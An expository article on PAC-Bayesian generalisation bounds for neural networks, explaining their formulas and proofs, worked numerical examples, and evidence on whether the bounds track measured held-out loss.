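# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for neural networks and how well they follow measured loss

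## What the bound promises and which losses it can be compared with

A PAC-Bayesian bound is an upper limit on the average loss of a machine-learning model on new data, computed from the data used to train it. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a stated margin. "Bayes" refers to the two probability distributions in the bound, a prior and a posterior, whose names come from Bayesian statistics. The first such bounds date from the late 1990s and were not specific to neural networks. Alquier (2024) recounts in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* that interest revived after Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy successfully applied one to a neural network in 2017.

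A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal in each. A loss function scores each output. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate.

### Training, held-out and population loss

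Suppose a network trains on 1,000 photographs and mislabels 20 of them, so its training loss is 0.02. It also mislabels 40 of 500 further photographs that played no part in training, so its held-out loss is 0.08. Users care about the population loss, which is the expected loss on a new photograph from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly without the whole source, but the held-out loss estimates it, with a standard error of about 0.012 for 500 photographs. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss, here roughly 0.06.

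Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that measuring the loss on held-out data and adding a margin for sampling error gives a valid guarantee. But the held-out data, typically 10 to 35 percent of the total, cannot be used for training. A bound computed from the training data does not require setting any aside. If it includes a term for complexity, it might also explain why one network generalises better than another, which a held-out loss does not.

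A bound and a measured loss can be compared only if both use the same loss function. Most PAC-Bayesian bounds concern the error rate, according to Alquier, though they extend directly to any loss with a fixed maximum. Training usually minimises a smoother loss, because the error rate gives an optimiser no useful gradient. A bound on the error rate should therefore be compared with a held-out error rate, since the loss reported during training may be a different quantity.

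### Why a limit on the whole class is useless for large networks

For a single network chosen before looking at the data, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the standard inequality puts the population loss at most about 0.005 above the training loss. This bound doesn't apply to a trained network, because the training procedure chose it for doing well on those examples. The classical remedy is to use a margin wide enough to cover every network that training could have produced. With finitely many candidates, the square of the margin grows with the logarithm of their number, so a million candidates need a margin of only about 0.013.

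This calculation gives no useful bound for neural networks. A modest image classifier may have 1.65 million weights. If each weight uses 32 bits, the number of possible networks is 2 to the power of about 53 million, and the same formula gives a margin of about 19, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Learning theory has better measures of a class than a count of bit patterns. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit labels assigned by coin flips. These measures do not help either, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) illustrated why in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones, then trained ordinary networks on it without changing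 the training settings.

Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, a convolutional image classifier, fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, which is chance. With the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training set, and its test accuracy was 85.75%. Neither run used data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore about 0.90 with random labels and 0.14 with true ones, although the architecture and number of examples were the same. On ImageNet, a far larger dataset, a bigger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted all the labels, while its test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted.

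Any bound on the gap that depends only on the class of networks and the number of examples has the same value for true labels as for random ones. Barring an unlucky draw of examples, it must be at least 0.90 to hold for the network trained on random labels, so it is at least 0.90 for the network trained on true labels too. Zhang and colleagues make this argument using Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum of 1 for networks that can fit any labels. They extend the objection to uniform stability, a measure of how much a training algorithm's output changes when one example changes, because it also ignores the labels.

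*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against the idea that the training algorithm in practice reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If the effective class were simple, the generalisation gap would have to be small. Failure on new random labels is unavoidable, so the network would also have had to fail on the training set, which it did not.

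Complaints of this kind are older than deep learning. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* cites practitioners who, in the early 1990s, already found limits based on the VC dimension far too pessimistic. It attributes this partly to the worst-case assumption that an adversary may choose the hardest possible thing to learn. Researchers lacked a bound that could take different values for a network that had learned something and one that had memorised noise, which requires the bound to depend on the trained network.

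### The promise

The PAC-Bayesian approach replaces the count of candidates with a comparison between two distributions over the weights.

The prior is a distribution the analyst fixes without looking at the data used to compute the bound. It might, for instance, spread probability around the network's random initial weights. The posterior is any distribution chosen after seeing the data. Despite the name, it need not come from Bayes' rule. A common choice is a distribution of small random perturbations around the trained weights.

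The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is the average, over weights drawn from the posterior, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of posterior density to prior density, and its unit is the nat. For example, suppose the prior gives equal probability to 1,000 networks. A posterior that puts all its probability on one of them has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, while one that gives equal probability to 100 of them has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The divergence is zero if the posterior equals the prior, and infinite if the posterior gives probability to weights that the prior rules out.

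Alquier explains that this quantity replaces the logarithm of the number of candidates. This substitution lets the theory deal with infinitely many networks. It also changes what determines a bound's tightness, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) attributes to the size of the class in the older bounds and to prior knowledge about the possible models in the PAC-Bayesian ones.

The last ingredient is the confidence level, 1 − δ, where δ is a small probability of failure such as 0.05. The promise then runs as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, the following holds for every posterior at once: the population loss, averaged over networks drawn from the posterior, is no greater than their average training loss plus a complexity term. The complexity term grows with the KL divergence and shrinks as the number of examples grows. (The next section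 gives the formulas.)

Because the bound holds for every posterior at once, an analyst can look at the data, train a dozen networks, build a posterior around each, and keep the one with the smallest bound without correcting for the search, as long as the prior stays fixed.

The probability is over the draw of the training data. If a hundred laboratories each collected their own training set and computed a bound with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about five of the bounds to be false. A laboratory could not tell from its training data alone whether its own bound was false.

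In its standard version, the guarantee requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution, that new data come from the same distribution, and that the loss have a maximum. The prior does not have to be right, although a bad one makes the bound large. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, presents this as the attraction of the approach, because a Bayesian prior can encode knowledge of the domain and the guarantee holds even if that knowledge is mistaken.

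Picard-Weibel and colleagues give a case small enough to check by hand, with two predictors and 500 examples. One predictor makes no mistakes on the examples, the other is wrong on half of them, and the prior gives each a probability of one half. The posterior that minimises their chosen bound puts practically all its weight on the predictor that makes no mistakes. Even so, with δ = 0.05 the bound is still 0.062. Training loss contributes nothing to that figure. The KL divergence, ln 2, contributes about 0.007, and the remaining 0.055 comes from the finite sample and the confidence level.

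### Where the bounds came from

*A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) took the first step. Its bound used the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of hypotheses consistent with the data, according to Shawe-Taylor's later summary in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. A larger sphere gave a better guarantee. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) gave one bound for a countable list of hypotheses, with a penalty for each that depends on the logarithm of its prior probability, and another for a hypothesis picked at random from a chosen subset. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended this to arbitrary posteriors, with the KL divergence as the penalty. McAllester was thinking of cases such as mixtures of decision trees, where exponentially many models fit about equally well and a posterior spread over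 all of them has a better guarantee than any single model.

### Three comparisons in one question

"Does the bound track the loss?" sounds like one question, but the answer depends on which loss.

The bound partly follows the training loss by construction, because the training loss is one of its terms. If the complexity term were the same for every network, the bound and the training loss would differ only by a constant. A straight-line relationship between the two is therefore little evidence about generalisation.

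Users want the bound to follow held-out loss, so that when they choose between two networks, the one with the lower bound does better on new data. But a bound can rank networks correctly even when its complexity term contributes nothing to the ranking. Suppose network A has a training loss of 0.02 and a held-out loss of 0.10, network B has 0.06 and 0.12, and the complexity term is 0.20 for both. The bounds are then 0.22 and 0.26, which put the networks in the right order, but the training losses alone would have given the same order.

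Comparing the bound with the generalisation gap is a stricter test than comparing it with held-out loss, because subtracting the training loss from both sides leaves only the complexity term to match the gap. In the example, the gap falls from 0.08 to 0.06 between A and B while the complexity term does not change. A theory that aims to explain generalisation must account for such a difference. Often the networks in a study all fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gap nearly equals the held-out loss. Any success of the bound must then come from its complexity term, provided that the networks drawn from the posterior fit the data equally well.

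Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, give a real example of easy agreement between bound and loss. They analysed one of the tightest known bounds for neural networks, which works by compressing the network first. As they enlarged the training set, the compressed network's training error grew towards its test error, while the KL divergence hardly changed. The complexity term still shrank, but because the KL divergence was divided by more examples, not because it reflected a change in the networks. Zhang and Louis attribute the bound's tightness mainly to the training-error term.

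### Tight, vacuous, and tracking

A bound is tight if it is numerically close to the population loss. It is vacuous if it is no better than the trivial limit, which is 100% for an error rate. It tracks the loss across a stated set of trained networks if it rises and falls with the measured loss, however far apart the two values are.

The following numbers, which are invented, show how far apart these properties can be.

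| Network | Held-out loss | Bound P | Bound Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.12 | 2.9 |

Bound P is fairly tight. It certifies that each network errs on at most 14% of new examples, which might be all that a safety engineer needs. But anyone who used it to choose a network would pick C, the worst of the three. Bound Q ranks the networks correctly, but its values are above 1, so it certifies nothing about their error rates.

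A very tight bound also tracks the loss, except for small differences. If a bound never exceeds the population loss by more than 0.01, it must rank two networks correctly when their losses differ by more than 0.01. Bound P can rank networks incorrectly because its slack, up to 0.09, is larger than the differences between their losses. But a bound can track the loss without being tight. Adding 5 to every value of a bound leaves its ranking unchanged but makes it useless as a guarantee. This is why researchers who care about tracking often drop the constants and minor terms from a bound and study what remains as a generalisation measure, a number meant to predict the loss or the gap without a guarantee.

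Much of the praise for PAC-Bayesian bounds is for their tightness. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) ranks them among the most effective theoretical tools for studying generalisation in deep learning, citing non-vacuous bounds for neural networks and large language models. These results are an achievement, given that the class-based margin above came to 19, but they do not show that the bound rises when the loss rises. Testing that requires many trained networks, a bound or measure for each, and a statistic for how well the ranking by bound or measure agrees with the ranking by loss.

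The choice of networks matters as much as the choice of statistic. Zhang and Louis found that a well-regarded PAC-Bayesian measure was less sensitive than many other measures to small changes in the training settings. They then held the settings fixed and trained the same architecture on three image datasets of increasing difficulty. The test errors differed clearly, but the measure was nearly identical for all three.

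## How the bound combines training loss and KL divergence

PAC-Bayesian bounds combine the same few quantities in different formulas. Let n be the number of training examples, δ the permitted probability that the bound fails, P the prior and Q the posterior. A single network h has training loss r(h) and population loss R(h), both between 0 and 1. Averaging these over networks drawn from Q gives r(Q) and R(Q). KL(Q‖P) is the KL divergence of Q from P. Each formula bounds R(Q) using r(Q) and KL(Q‖P).

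### Three formulas

The best-known form goes back to McAllester and adds a square root to the training loss:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ]

McAllester's 1999 bound, as Alquier reproduces it, was slightly larger than the modern one. It had ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 instead of ln(2√n/δ), and 2n − 1 instead of 2n. The difference hardly matters when KL(Q‖P) is thousands of nats, as it often is for neural networks.

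John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a sharper form in 2001, which measures the distance between the two losses by a binary relative entropy instead of by subtraction. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, which first circulated in 2004, tightened it to the version now in use:

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

Here kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. It is zero when p = q and grows as q moves away from p. The upper bound on the population loss is the largest q that satisfies the inequality when p is the training loss. This q has no closed-form formula, but a computer can find it quickly.

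K will denote the right-hand side. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, quote the corresponding limit for one network tested on n fresh examples as ln(1/δ)/n. The numerator of K is larger by KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n) nats because the PAC-Bayesian bound allows the posterior to be chosen after seeing the data.

The linear form is due to Olivier Catoni, who developed the technique at length in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007):

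R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ

The analyst must choose the positive number λ before seeing the data. Its inverse, 1/λ, is a temperature in the sense of statistical physics, and it sets the weight of each nat of KL divergence. Picard-Weibel and colleagues write the formula in terms of the temperature, so the temperature of 0.01 in their two-predictor example corresponds to λ = 100 here.

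### Why the relative-entropy form holds

Start with one network h, chosen without looking at the data. Its training loss varies from one draw of the training set to another, and n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) is large when the training loss happens to fall far from the population loss. Maurer proves that this happens rarely enough to keep the average of the exponential small. With E_S for the average over draws of the training set, and n at least 8,

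E_S[ exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) ] ≤ 2√n

To see where √n comes from, let the loss be the error rate and write μ for R(h). The probability of exactly k errors in n examples is the binomial coefficient times μ^k (1 − μ)^(n−k). When k errors occur, the exponential equals (k/(nμ))^k ((n − k)/(n(1 − μ)))^(n−k). Multiplying the two cancels μ, so the average depends only on n. Stirling's approximation for factorials then shows that the average is below roughly √(πn/2) + 2. For 60,000 examples this is about 309, while the simpler limit 2√n is 490. For other losses between 0 and 1, a convexity argument shows that the average cannot be larger.

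The limit holds for every h, so it also holds on average over networks drawn from the prior. Because the prior does not depend on the training set, the order of averaging over networks and training sets does not matter. M, the average of the exponential over the prior, varies with the training set, and its average over training sets is at most 2√n.

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, M is no greater than 2√n/δ. No posterior has appeared yet, which is why the finished bound covers every posterior at once. (Maurer applies Markov's inequality last and reaches the same result.)

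A change of measure now turns the average over the prior into an average over whichever posterior the analyst likes. For any function f of the network,

E_Q[f(h)] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f(h))]

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the prior and the posterior. The reason is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Rewrite E_P[exp(f(h))] as an average over Q, with each network weighted by P(h)/Q(h). The logarithm of that average is at least the average over Q of f(h) + ln(P(h)/Q(h)), which is E_Q[f(h)] − KL(Q‖P).

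Setting f(h) to n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) makes the last term ln M, so the posterior average of n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Because kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, Jensen's inequality implies that kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the posterior average of kl(r(h)‖R(h)). Dividing by n gives the bound.

Maurer replaced ln(2n) in the earlier version with ln(2√n), and n − 1 with n. Maurer describes the gain as "not spectacular", and it shows mostly in the confidence level. With 10,000 examples, a limit that held with a failure probability of 1 in 100 under the old formula now holds with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. For the error rate, the exponential average is also at least √n, so removing the √n term altogether would need a different kind of proof.

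### From relative entropy to the square root

Pinsker's inequality is kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)². Substituting it into the relative-entropy form gives 2(R(Q) − r(Q))² ≤ K, and solving for R(Q) gives McAllester's form, R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √(K/2).

The square-root form of the bound is much looser than the kl form for accurate classifiers, because it relies on Pinsker's inequality, which is loose at low error rates. As q increases from p, the slope of kl(p‖q) is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) never exceeds 1/4, the slope is at least 4(q − p), and integrating this from p to q gives Pinsker's lower bound of 2(q − p)². The true slope is close to 4(q − p) when q is near one half. At q = 0.05, q(1 − q) is 0.0475, so the true slope is more than five times as large as 4(q − p).

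### The linear form and its best posterior

The linear form has almost the same proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on averages of bounded quantities, bounds the exponential moment, which is the average of exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) over training sets, by exp(λ²/(8n)). The remaining steps (the prior average, Markov's inequality and the change of measure) are the same as before.

The attraction of this form is that one can find its best posterior exactly. Once λ is fixed, only r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ depends on Q. Define a distribution G that reweights the prior in favour of networks with low training loss:

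G(h) = P(h) exp(−λ r(h)) / Z, with Z = E_P[exp(−λ r(h))]

Writing out the KL divergence of Q from G gives KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) + λ r(Q) + ln Z, and therefore

r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ = (KL(Q‖G) − ln Z) / λ

Z does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖G) is zero when Q equals G and positive otherwise. So G, the Gibbs posterior, minimises the bound. If the loss is the average negative log-likelihood and λ = n, G is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

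The temperature λ controls how much more probability G gives to networks with lower training loss. Suppose two networks have equal prior probability and training losses of 0.03 and 0.01. With λ = 100, G gives the second network e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of the first. With λ = 1,000, the ratio is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

The lowest value the bound can take is −ln(Z)/λ plus terms that do not depend on the network. Z is the average, over the prior, of a function that depends only on the training loss. If two architectures have priors that produce the same distribution of training losses, they have the same lowest bound, even if one does much better on new data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide class of PAC-Bayesian bounds, including the square-root and relative-entropy forms.

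For a particular posterior, the bound is smallest when λ = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which makes the linear form nearly the same as the square-root form. But this λ depends on the posterior, and therefore on the data. Alquier describes the usual remedy, which is to fix a list of candidate values in advance and account for choosing among them by adding the logarithm of the list's length to ln(1/δ). A list of all whole numbers up to 60,000 adds 11 nats.

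Nobody can compute Z for a network with a million weights, so researchers restrict the posterior to a convenient family, nearly always Gaussians, and look for a good member of it.

### The divergence between two Gaussians

Let the prior be a Gaussian centred on weights w₀, with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, and let the posterior be the same Gaussian moved to the trained weights w. Then

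KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

where ‖w − w₀‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The derivation takes two lines. At weights v, the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density is (‖v − w₀‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/(2σ²). For v drawn from the posterior, the first squared distance averages ‖w − w₀‖² + dσ², where d is the number of weights, and the second averages dσ². The number of weights cancels.

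When the posterior noise s differs from the prior noise σ, the KL divergence gains a second term, (d/2)(s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1), where d is the number of weights. For the classifier with 1.65 million weights from the previous section, posterior noise at half the prior's level would add about 525,000 nats. With 60,000 examples, that alone makes the bound vacuous. The choice of noise level also affects the training loss of the randomised network, and the next section covers this trade-off.

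### Two networks compared

Take n = 60,000, the size of the training set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and δ = 0.05. The term ln(2√n/δ) is then 9.2. Suppose the trained weights of one network lie at a distance of 20 from the prior's centre, with noise of 0.2. The KL divergence is 400/0.08 = 5,000 nats, and K is 5,009.2/60,000, or 0.0835. (A prior that has already learned the task can make this far smaller. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports a divergence of 4.7 nats on MNIST with a pretrained prior.)

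If this network's training error, averaged over the noise, is 3%, the square-root form gives a bound of 0.03 + √0.0417, or 23.4%. The relative-entropy form gives 15.4%. Both use the same training error, divergence and confidence level, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from the looseness of Pinsker's inequality.

Now suppose a second network has a training error of 1%, but its weights have moved further, to a distance of about 25.3, which gives a KL divergence of 8,000 nats. Its square-root bound is 26.8%, higher than for the network with 3% training error, because the complexity term has grown from 20.4 to 25.8 points while the training error has fallen by only two points. The bound therefore ranks the two networks in the opposite order to their training errors. Whether this ranking is correct depends on their held-out errors, which the formula does not include.

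The relative-entropy form ranks the two networks in the same order, but the bounds are much closer, at 15.4% and 15.9%. If the network with 1% training error had a slightly smaller divergence of 7,000 nats, the two formulas would rank the networks differently. Its square-root bound would be 25.2%, still the worse of the two, but its relative-entropy bound would be 14.4%, now the better. Both formulas give valid guarantees from the same training error and divergence, so a finding that "the PAC-Bayesian bound" ranks networks well or badly can depend on which formula the researchers used.

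### How strongly each term moves the bound

In the square-root form, each percentage point of training error adds one percentage point to the bound. Each additional nat of KL divergence adds less as the divergence grows, because the divergence is under the square root. At 5,000 nats, it takes about 490 more nats to raise the bound by one percentage point.

*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives the corresponding slopes for the relative-entropy form. With p for the training loss and q for the resulting bound, the slope in K is 1/((1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q). The slope in p is the slope in K multiplied by [ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) − ln(p/q)]. For the network with 3% training error, the slopes in K and p are 1.05 and 1.86. One more percentage point of training error raises the bound by nearly two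 points, about the same increase as from 1,060 extra nats of KL divergence. Relative to the KL divergence, the relative-entropy form gives training error about twice the weight that the square-root form does, so the two forms can produce different rankings.

Doubling the distance or halving the noise quadruples the KL divergence. With a KL divergence of 20,000 nats and a training error of 3%, the square-root bound is 43.8% and the relative-entropy bound is 36.3%.

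If r(Q) is zero, the relative-entropy form reduces to R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−K), which is close to K when K is small. For a fixed sample size and confidence level, this bound depends only on the KL divergence. With Gaussians of equal noise, it therefore ranks networks by how far their weights are from the prior's centre. If that distance is unrelated to held-out loss in the networks under study, the bound will also be unrelated to held-out loss.

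This holds exactly only if the training error, averaged over the noise, is very close to zero. At a KL divergence of 5,000 nats, the relative-entropy bound is 8.0% with no training error and 8.5% with a training error of 0.1%. With no training error, the KL divergence would have to rise by about 330 nats to increase the bound by the same amount.

When the training loss is zero, the relative-entropy form also shrinks faster with more data than the square-root form. If the divergence stayed at 5,000 nats while the training set grew fourfold to 240,000, the square-root form would halve, from 20.4% to 10.2%. The relative-entropy form would fall from 8.0% to 2.1%, nearly in proportion to 1/n. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) attributes this "fast convergence rate" to the binary relative entropy, since bounds without a posterior also have it when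 they use that function.

### What newer formulas gain

The exact relative-entropy form has no closed formula, so researchers have proposed many approximations that are easier to optimise during training. García-Pérez and colleagues add two, one sharpening a quadratic formula that earlier work used as a training objective and the other sharpening a 2013 formula by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) uses a simpler approximation, twice the sum of the training loss and K. The table applies each formula to the two example networks, with r standing for r(Q).

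| Formula for the limit on R(Q) | Training error 3%, KL 5,000 | Training error 1%, KL 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolstikhin–Seldin: r + √(2rK) + 2K | 26.8% | 32.9% |
| Square root: r + √(K/2) | 23.4% | 26.8% |
| Doubled sum: 2(r + K) | 22.7% | 28.7% |
| Quadratic: (√(r + K/2) + √(K/2))² | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Quadratic, sharpened by García-Pérez and colleagues | 21.8% | 28.4% |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin, sharpened by García-Pérez and colleagues: r + √(2rK) + K | 18.4% | 19.5% |
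| Relative entropy, solved exactly | 15.4% | 15.9% |

According to the textbook, the exact form is always at least as tight as the best of its approximations, so none of these formulas improves the guarantee for a network that is already trained. They are useful during training, where the choice of formula determines how much weight each term gets. García-Pérez and colleagues tested this on MNIST, using priors centred on random initial weights and a network with two hidden layers of 600 units. Training on the quadratic formula gave a bound of 42.5% on the error rate, while their sharpened Tolstikhin–Seldin formula gave 33.5%. Training with the exact gradients of the relative-entropy form gave 35.6%. When they tuned the weight on the KL term separately for each objective, all three gave 31.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from a better balance between the two terms, which a tuning constant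 can also provide.

In the MNIST runs, the training error term put the bounds in the same order as the measured loss. The held-out errors of the randomised networks were 29.2%, 19.7% and 16.3%, and the bounds were 42.5%, 35.6% and 33.5%. The KL divergence per example rose across the same runs, from 0.033 to 0.052 to 0.065 nats, while training error stayed within about a percentage point of held-out error. Three runs prove little, but this is the easy kind of agreement described in the previous section.

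On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained bounds of 74% to 76% for small convolutional networks, which they present as the first non-vacuous bounds on that dataset obtained without a prior learned from data. Their larger networks still had vacuous bounds.

Guan and colleagues instead remove the term ln(2√n) when the set of networks is finite, the prior gives each network the same probability, and the posterior picks out one. In their experiment, with 50 classifiers and as few as 100 examples, this lowers K from 0.106 to 0.076. With 60,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000 nats, removing the term would lower the bound by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The resulting bound is the older "Occam's razor" bound, which they derive in a new way.

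*Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) develops bounds that hold on average over training sets instead of with high probability. These "mean approximately correct" (MAC) bounds can be informative where no useful high-probability bound exists, but they do not give a guarantee for the network from a particular training run.

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports a much larger gain, with bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on MNIST for networks with between 7,850 and 4.2 million weights, but its argument has a gap. The paper places the prior and posterior on data distributions instead of weights, and correctly shows that the divergence between the weight distributions is no greater than the full divergence between these two. It then replaces the full divergence with one computed after dividing the data space into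 cells. This new divergence may be smaller than the one between the weight distributions, but a valid bound needs it to be at least as large. The theorem allows any division into cells, and with a single cell the divergence is zero. The theorem would then give a low error bound for any network that fits its training data, including one trained on random labels.

Changing the formula may do little to tighten the bound further. Alquier summarises work suggesting that, apart from the ln(2√n) term, no member of a general family of PAC-Bayesian bounds is tighter on average than the relative-entropy form. That term is negligible for large networks, so a substantially smaller bound requires a smaller divergence or a lower training loss.

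### Losses without a maximum

The formulas above assume a loss between 0 and 1. For a loss with a different maximum, the analyst divides the loss by that maximum, applies the bound and multiplies the result by the same maximum. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. That probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, so cross-entropy has no maximum to divide by.

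The proof then breaks at the exponential moment. The function kl makes no sense for losses above 1, and Hoeffding's inequality needs a limited range. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from a general version of the linear form that leaves the moment in place. Instead of λ/(8n), it has Ψ/λ, where

Ψ = ln E_P E_S[ exp(λ(R(h) − r(h))) ]

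Ψ contains the unknown population loss, so computing it requires further assumptions. Lemire Paquin and colleagues assume that the outputs of each network h are no larger than a bound a(h), which may differ between networks, and that the loss changes by at most ℓ per unit of output. Under these assumptions, Ψ is at most the logarithm of the prior average of exp(λ²ℓ²a(h)²/(2n)).

This average is taken over the prior, so networks with very large outputs can dominate it even if training would never produce them. Suppose ℓ is 1 and a(h) is the absolute value of a single Gaussian weight with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The average is then finite only when λ is below √n/0.2, or about 1,225 for 60,000 examples. With λ below that limit, a divergence of 5,000 nats adds more than 4 to the bound, which exceeds the cross-entropy of 2.3 from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

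One way to limit the cross-entropy is to mix the predicted probabilities with a small share α of the uniform distribution, which gives a maximum of ln(c/α) for c classes. *Combinatorial Characterizations of the Learnability of Conditional Distributions* (2026) uses this older technique in a different branch of learning theory. With ten classes and α = 0.01, the maximum is 6.9, so the square-root complexity term for a divergence of 5,000 nats is 6.9 × 0.204, or 1.4. Reducing α to 0.0001 distorts the predictions less but raises that term to 2.4, which is more than the cross-entropy of uniform guessing (2.3).

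The alternative is to assume that extreme losses are rare enough. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) imposes a condition of this type. The logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, satisfies it near the best predictor if the network's raw outputs are bounded and a margin condition holds. In *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using two earlier bounds with conditions of this type as objectives. The bounds were 5.17 and 5.08 and hardly fell during training, although the network's test loss with random initial weights was only 2.30. The researchers propose a weaker condition, which limits the exponential moment only over a chosen range of λ and lets the limit depend on the prior. This makes the bound small enough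 to train on, but the limit has to be estimated from the training data, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on that estimate.

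## The loss in the bound is that of a randomised network

The bounds in the previous section limit R(Q), the average population loss of networks drawn from the posterior. This is the loss of a randomised network, which draws new weights for each prediction. People usually deploy a single network with the trained weights w instead. Adding noise to the weights works for any architecture, but the resulting bound does not apply to the network without the noise, as Fortier-Dubois, Leblanc and colleagues point out in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Aggregated Binary Activated Neural Networks with Probabilities over Representations* (2021).

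The training loss in the bound is therefore r(Q), the average training loss with noisy weights, and not the figure that a training run reports. If u is the noise, it has two parts:

r(Q) = r(w) + [average of r(w + u) − r(w)]

The part in brackets is the sharpness, the amount by which noise raises the training loss. If a network mislabels 0.1% of its training examples and noise raises this to 2.8% on average, the sharpness is 2.7 percentage points. For a smooth loss and small noise of standard deviation σ, the sharpness is about σ²T/2, where T is the sum of the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to each weight. The first-derivative terms average to zero because the noise is as likely to lower a weight as to raise it.

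Sharpness means little by itself, because noise of a given size disturbs a network with small weights more than one with large weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, argue that it is informative when combined with the size of the weights. A PAC-Bayesian bound combines the two through the KL divergence, which grows with the distance of the weights from the prior's centre.

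### How much noise to add

More noise lowers the KL divergence and usually raises the noisy training loss. To see the trade-off, take the network from the previous section whose weights lie at a distance of 20 from the prior's centre, with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Suppose that it makes no training errors without noise, that T is 1.5, and that the prior and posterior have the same noise level. The square-root form then gives these values:

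| Noise σ | KL divergence (nats) | Noisy training error | Complexity term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,000 | 0.8% | 40.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 3.0% | 20.4% | 23.4% |
| 0.3 | 2,222 | 6.8% | 13.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 18.8% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

The best noise level is close to 0.3, where sharpness makes up a third of the bound and the complexity term two thirds. If T were eight times as large, the best noise level would halve and the bound would double to about 41%.

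At a fixed noise level, more data shrinks the complexity term but not the sharpness. To keep lowering both, the analyst has to reduce the noise as the data grows. In this example, the bound therefore falls only in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples, so eight times as much data would halve it.

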